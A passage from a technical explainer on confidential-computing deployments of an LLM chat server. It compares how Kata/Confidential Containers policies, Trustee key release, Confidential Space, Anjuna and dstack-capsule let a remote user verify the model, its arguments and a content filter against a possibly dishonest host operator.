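export VLLM_API_KEY="$(cat /handshake/key)"
exec vllm serve "$@"
```

The filter adds the key to each request it forwards, and vLLM rejects requests without the key. If the host never starts the filter, vLLM never starts either. If the host stops the filter later, clients still can't use vLLM directly, because they don't know the key. A script that only waited for the filter to start would not protect vLLM after the filter stopped. vLLM has traditionally checked its key only on URL paths that begin with `/v1`, so the owner should also keep `--host=127.0.0.1`.

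The owner could instead put both programs in one container, with a start script that stops everything if either program exits. The host then can't start one without the other. But the two programs have to share an image, and a flaw in the filter would give an attacker easier access to vLLM's files.

None of these remedies proves that the filter works properly. If its list of forbidden topics comes from a ConfigMap, the host can supply an empty list, and the filter will start normally, send the right key and let everything through. The owner should put the list in the image or in an argument. If the filter relies on an outside service to classify prompts, the host can cut that connection, so the filter should reject a prompt when it gets no reply.

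The owner can also remove the filter openly by publishing a new policy without it. Contrast gives users some protection against such changes. Its Coordinator service checks each pod's evidence and issues certificates. When the owner updates the list of permitted policies, the Coordinator replaces the key that signs those certificates. Edgeless Systems advises users who don't trust the owner to accept only certificates that trace back to the signing certificate they received when they verified the deployment. Users who do this can't connect to the changed chat server until they verify the deployment again.

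## What a remote verifier must check, and designs that simplify the check

A user of the chat server can't inspect the cluster. They have the attestation evidence, whatever documents the owner publishes, and a promise such as "this service runs the large model at full precision". To test the promise, the user or someone acting for them has to connect the evidence to the model step by step.

### From the evidence to the model

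Suppose the owner protects the weights with dm-verity. A small container opens the disk before vLLM starts, and its arguments include the root hash. The verifier then works through these steps:

1. Check that the signature on the evidence traces back to AMD or Intel, and that the evidence contains the hash of the key that encrypts the current connection. Without the second check, the host could show evidence from an honest guest and connect the user to another machine.
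2. Compare the launch measurement with the value for a guest release that has no known flaws.
3. Read the initdata hash from the evidence.
4. Obtain the initdata document. Even the host can supply it, because the next step detects changes.
5. Hash the document and compare the result with the value from step 3.
6. Read the permitted arguments, variables, mounts and containers in the agent policy.
7. Establish what is in the image, on the weights disk and in every other file that the arguments name.
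8. Compare all this with the promise.

Step 2 involves checking several values. According to Edgeless Systems, the reference values for AMD processors in Contrast's manifest, the file that defines a deployment, include a minimum firmware level and guest settings. The GPU needs its own check. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes a setup in which Red Hat's version of Trustee forwards GPU evidence to an NVIDIA service, which reports the hardware model, the firmware version and whether confidential computing is on. A verifier who uses this setup relies on NVIDIA's report.

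Step 5 has caused trouble. The owner can choose SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512, but AMD's field holds 32 bytes and Intel's holds 48, so the verifier has to fit the hash to the field the same way Kata does. According to a Red Hat bug report, the instructions for bare-metal servers had administrators calculate a value for a TPM register that those servers don't have, so the initdata check failed. Red Hat's chapter for version 1.12 still includes the calculation, although the company now also offers a tool that generates reference values from the initdata file. A wrong expected value makes the verifier reject an honest guest, which is safe in itself but may tempt an administrator to turn the check off.

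Some verifiers stop after step 2. NVIDIA's *Attestation* warns that a complete check also covers the requests that the host may make to the Kata agent, so verifiers must also read the policy in step 6. They should treat the policy's entries as limits, because the host can still leave out variables and containers.

The verifier must check the policy's rules as well as its data, because one loosened comparison can stop the policy from enforcing an argument list that looks exact. It can compare the rules with those in the genpolicy release that the owner claims to have used. Because small differences between policies are easy to miss, Edgeless Systems recommends avoiding most of this work by regenerating the manifest from the owner's files. The user then reviews ordinary Kubernetes YAML and compares hashes. This requires the same tool version and inputs, so it won't work if the owner can't publish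 the files because they contain passwords.

Contrast also reduces the number of guests a user has to check. The user runs `contrast verify` with a trusted manifest. The command checks the Coordinator's hardware evidence and software, and requires the Coordinator's current manifest to match the trusted one exactly. The Coordinator checks the pods before issuing their certificates. The command also saves the initdata documents that the manifest refers to, so a user who didn't generate them can still read them.

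### When the owner publishes only a hash

An owner may want to keep the initdata document private, perhaps because the policy contains a token or reveals how the service works. If the owner publishes only the hash, the user can compare it with the evidence in step 3 but can't complete the later steps.

The comparison still shows that the host didn't replace the owner's document, and a user who repeats it later can tell whether the document has changed. But it doesn't distinguish list A from list B, because both produce valid hashes.

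A user who knew every other detail could build one document with list A and another with list B, hash both, and see which hash matches. A single unknown value, such as a random token, makes this impractical.

The owner could show the document to an auditor, who would sign a statement that this hash belongs to a configuration with the large model. The user would then rely on the auditor instead of the owner's word.

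Publishing the document doesn't necessarily complete the chain either:

| What the user has besides the evidence | What the user can establish |
|---|---|
| Reference values for the guest | Genuine hardware started a known guest |
| The expected initdata hash | The guest received the owner's document, whatever it contains |
| The initdata document | Which arguments, variables, mounts and containers the policy permits |
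| The image as well, and a root hash in the policy | Which exact files vLLM can load |
| A public copy of the model with the same root hash | That the weights are those of the public model |

With a plain path such as `/models/large`, the user can get only as far as the third row. For the last row, the user can build the dm-verity disk image from the public commit and compare root hashes. This works if the build produces the same bytes every time, as it does with Tinfoil's tool.

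A private model has no public copy to compare with the root hash. The hash can show that the server uses the same weights as last week, or the same weights that an auditor tested, but the user can't confirm that they belong to the advertised model.

### Who wrote the policy

If the owner advertises the large model and writes a policy for list B, the first seven steps can all succeed. The signature is genuine, the guest is up to date, the hashes agree, and the small model's weights match their root hash. The verifier discovers the problem only in step 8, and only if the promise is precise enough to compare.

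A useful promise specifies the model's commit or root hash, the precision, the chat template and the context limit, so that the user can look for the same values in the policy and files. A promise to serve "our best model" can't fail this comparison, because it gives no values to compare. The owner's signature on the policy would only confirm who wrote the policy, so it wouldn't make a vague promise more precise.

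Who writes the policies also matters after the first check, because the policies can be updated. According to Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator*, the manifest contains a digest of the workload owner's public key, which the Coordinator uses to authenticate later updates. Whoever holds the matching private key can replace the policies. If the owner stores that key on the host, for example in a deployment pipeline the host operator runs, the operator can approve list B as if it were the owner.

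A large customer that rents a dedicated server could write the policy itself. It would then already have the policy and know what each setting means, so steps 4 to 6 would require little more than comparing hashes. Most users of a shared service can't write their own policy, because one policy serves thousands of them.

### Releasing a key only for one hash

Trustee can act on the initdata hash automatically. When a guest requests a secret, an attestation policy first compares the evidence with reference values. A resource policy then determines whether the guest may have that secret.

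The default resource policy is much too loose for the chat server. According to Confidential Containers, it rejects a request only if the evidence comes from the software that generates fake evidence for tests. The host could therefore start a genuine confidential virtual machine with a modified agent and get the key to the weights. A built-in alternative policy also requires Trustee to approve the guest's software.

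For the chat server, the owner should go further and name the initdata hash. Leaving out the lines that recognize the requested key, the rule could look like this:

```rego
default allow = false

allow if {
  is_model_key
  input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
  input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]["init_data"] == "9d41..."
}
```

The second condition requires an approved guest, and the third requires the owner's document. If the host switches to a policy that permits list B, the hash changes and the model stays encrypted. In kvant's example, an administrator edits initdata to permit `oc exec`, after which the workload starts but "stays locked".

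Confidential DevHub's *Restrict resource access in Trustee* shows such a rule with three pods. The pods run the same image under the same agent policy, and their initdata documents differ only in a `pod_name` entry. Trustee releases the key for an encrypted dataset to pod 1 but not to pods 2 and 3, although all three pass attestation.

But the agent policy in all three documents allows every `CreateContainerRequest`. A host could start a guest with pod 1's initdata, so the hash would still match, and then ask for a container whose command fetches the key and prints it. The policy also lets the host read logs, so the host would get the key. The workshop also requires signed images, but its own image contains `curl`, so the host wouldn't need another image.

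Resource policies can check individual entries in initdata instead of the whole hash. This is convenient when many pods share a secret, but it can be dangerous. A rule that checks only for `pod_name = "pod1"` would accept any document with that entry, including one the host wrote with an agent policy that allows everything. The hash proves only that the guest received that document.

### Whom the key protects

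Key release mainly protects whoever owns the secret. If the weights are encrypted, the owner can keep them from the host and prevent the host from running them under another configuration.

This protects the user less. The host could ignore Trustee, start a small public model that needs no key, and serve it under the name "assistant". If the owner also keeps the private key for the server's certificate in Trustee, a host without that key can't impersonate the server. The user is then protected from the host but still relies on the owner to have chosen the right initdata hash.

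A user with sensitive data can reverse the arrangement. For example, a hospital can send encrypted records to the chat server and keep the decryption key in its own Trustee, which releases the key only for a hash whose document the hospital has reviewed. An owner who switches to list B then can't decrypt the records. This suits batches of documents better than ordinary chat, where the user's software can check the evidence before it sends each prompt.

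These checks depend on who controls Trustee. In Red Hat's setup, the resource policy and the reference values are ConfigMaps that an administrator can change with `oc edit`. If Trustee runs in the host's cluster, the host can add its own hash to the list of accepted hashes and obtain the key. kvant therefore runs Trustee on IBM's Hyper Protect, a separate confidential-computing platform that is meant to keep out even its own operator. Running Trustee on the owner's own servers is simpler and may be enough when only the owner needs protection.

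Red Hat's "Permissive" profile, meant for testing, allows every request for a secret. Whichever profile the owner chooses, a new installation starts with an empty list of reference values, which the owner has to fill before the comparison is meaningful.

### Settings built into the image

A verifier would have less to check if the image digest also fixed the command line. Google's Confidential Space, which runs a container in a confidential virtual machine without Kubernetes, comes close to this. An operator starts the machine with metadata variables that serve much the same purpose as a pod specification.

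Google Cloud's *Launch policies* describes how the image's author can restrict the operator with labels in the image. By default, the operator can't replace the image's Cmd. The author can permit this with `allow_cmd_override`, and can use `allow_env_override` to list the environment variables the operator may set. Variables that aren't on the list have no effect, according to Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables*.

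The labels are part of the image configuration, so the digest covers them along with the default arguments. For the chat server, the author could write this:

```dockerfile
FROM example/vllm@sha256:4f1c...
COPY large/ /models/large/
COPY chat.jinja /config/chat.jinja
CMD ["/models/large", "--served-model-name=assistant", "--chat-template=/config/chat.jinja"]
```

In the earlier notation, the command line in `process = merge(C, P)` now depends only on C, the image configuration. A user with the image can read the arguments and check the weights without opening a Rego policy. An operator who wants list B has to use a different image, which has a different digest.

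The author can undo this with one careless label. The list of permitted variables restricts which ones the operator can set, but not their values. If the image turns variables into vLLM arguments, as Runpod's does, permitting `QUANTIZATION` lets the operator start the large model with 4-bit weights without changing the digest. An author who permits a new Cmd gives up all control of the arguments. According to Google Cloud, other parties can protect themselves by checking the `container.cmd_override` attestation claim.

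The verifier still has to check the machine running the image. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Confidential Space and described a mistake a customer could make when giving a workload access to Amazon's cloud. If the customer's rule doesn't require the word `STABLE` in the attestation token, a workload on a debug version of Confidential Space could get the same access as one on the production version.

The same Dockerfile isn't enough in Kata, because the shim can send the agent a different command. The owner also needs an agent policy that requires the image's own command line. But the policy becomes shorter and changes less often, and most of what the user has to review is in one place.

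### Anjuna's measured configuration

Anjuna sells a different kind of confidential pod. The pod's owner writes a configuration file that looks like a pod specification, and a build tool puts this file and the container image into the guest's disk image. Anjuna measures the software during the build, and its Policy Manager compares later evidence with that measurement before releasing secrets.

The guest takes its settings from this file and ignores most of what Kubernetes sends. A version for the chat server could look like this:

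```yaml
pod:
  containers:
  - name: vllm
    image: example/vllm@sha256:4f1c...
    command: ["vllm", "serve", "/models/large",
      "--served-model-name=assistant",
      "--chat-template=/config/chat.jinja"]
    env:
    - name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE
      value: "1"
    files:
    - path: /config/chat.jinja
      value: |
        {% for m in messages %}...{% endfor %}
    untrusted:
      env:
        allow: [VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL]
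      paths:
        allow: [/models]
```

Anjuna's *The Confidential Pod Configuration File Reference* says that the guest always ignores the command from Kubernetes. The reference doesn't discuss `args` separately, but presumably the guest ignores those too. The guest accepts environment variables and volume mounts from Kubernetes only if the owner lists them under `untrusted`. That label makes it easy for a reviewer to see what the host still controls.

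| Change by the host | Result |
|---|---|
| Sends `/models/small` in the command | No effect |
| Adds `HF_ENDPOINT` | No effect |
| Leaves out `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` | No effect, because the value comes from the disk image |
| Mounts another chat template | No effect, because the path isn't listed |
| Sets `VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL=DEBUG` | vLLM uses the new value |
| Puts the small model on the volume for `/models` | vLLM loads it |

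The third and fourth rows improve on a generated Kata policy, which lets the host omit variables and choose the contents of mounted files. The last row shows the familiar problem with volumes.

If a variable is set in several places, the owner's configuration takes precedence, then a permitted value from Kubernetes, then the image's own value. Permitting `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` would therefore let the host override the image's value, unless the owner also sets one in `env`.

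Ignoring a setting can confuse honest administrators. An Anjuna pod starts with its built-in arguments, so someone who edits the arguments in the YAML file may wrongly believe the change has taken effect. Kata rejects a pod with the wrong arguments, and the owner gets an error.

The design currently supports only one container per pod, so the chat server's owner would have to put the filter and vLLM in the same container. Every change to a measured setting also requires a new disk image and a new reference value.

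The measurement identifies a disk, but an outside user can't work out from it what command the disk contains, just as they can't work out the initdata from a bare hash. The owner has to publish the configuration file, and the user needs a way to confirm that building the disk from it gives the same measurement.

### dstack-capsule and the hash of a pod specification

dstack-capsule, which its developers described in June 2026, puts a whole Kubernetes node inside one guest on Intel TDX. The kubelet and the container runtime run inside the guest, and several pods share it. The control plane stays outside and sends pod specifications to the guest.

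Evidence for a shared guest has to identify the pod as well as the machine. dstack-capsule does this in five steps:

1. While the node is in setup mode, it starts its privileged components and records them in RTMR[3], a hardware register to which software can add entries but not remove them.
2. The node switches permanently to secure mode. The developers call this a privilege fuse. The node now refuses pods that ask for special access, such as the host's network.
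3. An agent in the guest converts a pod's specification to a standard JSON form and hashes it with SHA-384.
4. When a program in the pod asks for evidence, the agent identifies the pod from information that the guest's kernel provides about the caller.
5. The agent puts the pod's unique ID, the hash of its specification and a workload ID in the report data, a field that the guest supplies, and the processor signs the result. Intel calls this signed evidence a quote.

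The standard form matters because two JSON files can mean the same thing but list their fields in a different order. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) fixes the order and the spelling of numbers, so for a pod specification P

pod hash = SHA-384( JCS(P) )

The hash covers the values in each list and their order, so changing `/models/large` to `/models/small` changes the hash. A user can read the pod specification instead of a policy that a tool derived from it. With the kubelet inside the guest, the host also can't quietly remove an argument, a variable or the filter container before they reach the runtime.

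The processor signs whatever pod hash the agent supplies, so the verifier relies on the agent, about 6,900 lines of Rust, to report the right pod. RTMR[3] identifies the agent's version but can't show that the agent has no bugs. Kata's initdata hash is harder to misreport because the processor fixes it at launch and no program in the guest can change it later.

### How the developers tested it

The developers first tested the switch to secure mode. Before the switch, the node accepted a privileged system component. After it, the node rejected a pod configured to use the host's network, and a second attempt to switch returned an error. The node also stayed in secure mode after a restart.

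They then started three pods with different images and environment variables. Intel's verification software accepted all three quotes, and each contained the right pod ID and specification hash. When a program tried to claim another pod's ID, the agent ignored the claim and returned the caller's real ID. Starting 20 pods left RTMR[3] unchanged.

The performance tests compared dstack-capsule with Confidential Containers:

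| Measurement | dstack-capsule | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to start a minimal pod | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
| Memory for each additional idle pod | About 2 MB | About 2,075 MB |
| Idle pods on a 64 GB machine | 86 | About 30 |

dstack-capsule also uses 793 MB for the components that all pods share. It stopped at 86 pods because of Kubernetes' default limit of 110 pods per node, 24 of which were system pods. Producing evidence took about 24 milliseconds.

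These results are convincing for many small pods but are weak evidence about an inference server. If a model needs 140 GB, saving 2 GB reduces memory use by only about 1.5%. The developers list support for confidential GPUs as future work, so dstack-capsule doesn't yet protect a chat server whose model runs on a GPU. They also postponed testing encrypted storage because their test disks would have given misleading results.

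The security tests are a reasonable start, but they check only a few known attacks on the developers' own system, and a formal proof is left to future work. Pods that share a guest also share its kernel, so a pod that breaks out of its container could attack its neighbours. Kata avoids this risk, while the developers rely on several layers of software isolation to prevent such attacks.

### Does Confidential Containers leave the pod unmeasured?

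When a pod has a generated policy in initdata, a verifier can tell one list of allowed containers from another. Confidential Containers describes how Trustee compares the initdata hash with the hardware evidence and makes the contents of initdata available to resource policies. The developers say that Confidential Containers attests only the guest's operating system and can't prove which containers run in it, which is true of the launch measurement but not of a pod with such a policy.

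The developers' criticism does apply to many examples in the documentation. Red Hat's sample policy and Confidential DevHub's three pods have initdata hashes but allow any container, so a verifier can learn almost nothing about the container's arguments from their evidence. An initdata policy describes what the host may start, while dstack-capsule's hash identifies the specification of the pod that requested the evidence. That hash is more exact, particularly for variables and containers that a Kata host could omit.

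### What the specification hash leaves out

A pod specification refers to ConfigMaps and volumes by name. In the example pod, the hash covers the names `chat-template` and `model-weights` but not the template or the weights themselves, so someone can replace either without changing the hash. Someone can also change which image a tag refers to without changing the hash.

A less obvious gap is that a hash of the pod specification covers a ConfigMap's name but not its contents. If the pod sets `VLLM_MODEL_REDIRECT_PATH` through `envFrom`, the host could redirect vLLM to another model on the volume by changing the ConfigMap, which the host's control plane supplies. If genpolicy derives a Kata policy from both the pod specification and the ConfigMap, the policy contains the variable's value and the agent refuses a different one.

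dstack-capsule would have to add the contents of each ConfigMap to the input of the hash to prevent this. Until then, the remedies for Kata work here too: the owner can write short settings directly in the specification and include a dm-verity root hash for the weights.

The conversion to a standard form can create gaps of its own. Kubernetes adds fields to a specification after the owner submits it, such as the name of the chosen node and a volume for access to the API server. With these fields included, the same pod could have a different hash on every node. A custom canonicalization script can remove them first, so the formula becomes

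pod hash = SHA-384( JCS( f(P) ) )

where f is the script. Any two specifications that f turns into the same text have the same hash. Removing the node's name is harmless. But a script that removes `args`, perhaps because an operator wants to adjust timeouts without publishing new hashes, makes list A and list B indistinguishable. A script that removes containers it recognizes as monitoring tools could hide a malicious proxy with a suitable name.

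A verifier therefore has to read the script and confirm through RTMR[3] or another attested value that the guest used that version. A script that removes a short list of known fields is safer than one that keeps only the fields its author considered important, because new Kubernetes fields will affect its hash until someone reviews them.

### The designs compared

The comparison below assumes that the verifier has checked the guest and can read the relevant configuration. It leaves out extra protection for volumes, such as dm-verity, which an owner could add to most of these designs.

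| Design | Arguments | Variables | File contents | Extra containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image digest alone | Host can change them | Host can change them | Image files only | Host can add them |
| Kata with a permissive sample policy | Host can change them | Host can change them | Host can add or replace files | Host can add them |
| Kata with a generated policy in initdata | Exact match | Fixed or matched to a pattern, but the host can omit them | Image files only | Refused, but the host can omit listed containers |
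| Confidential Space with default settings | Fixed in the image | Fixed in the image | Image files only | Operator can't add any through the image's settings |
| Anjuna | Fixed at build time | Fixed, except for names the owner lists as untrusted | Image files and files in the configuration | One container only |
| dstack-capsule | Covered by the hash | Literal values covered, ConfigMap values not | Image files only, if the specification uses a digest | Covered within the pod, but other pods share the guest |
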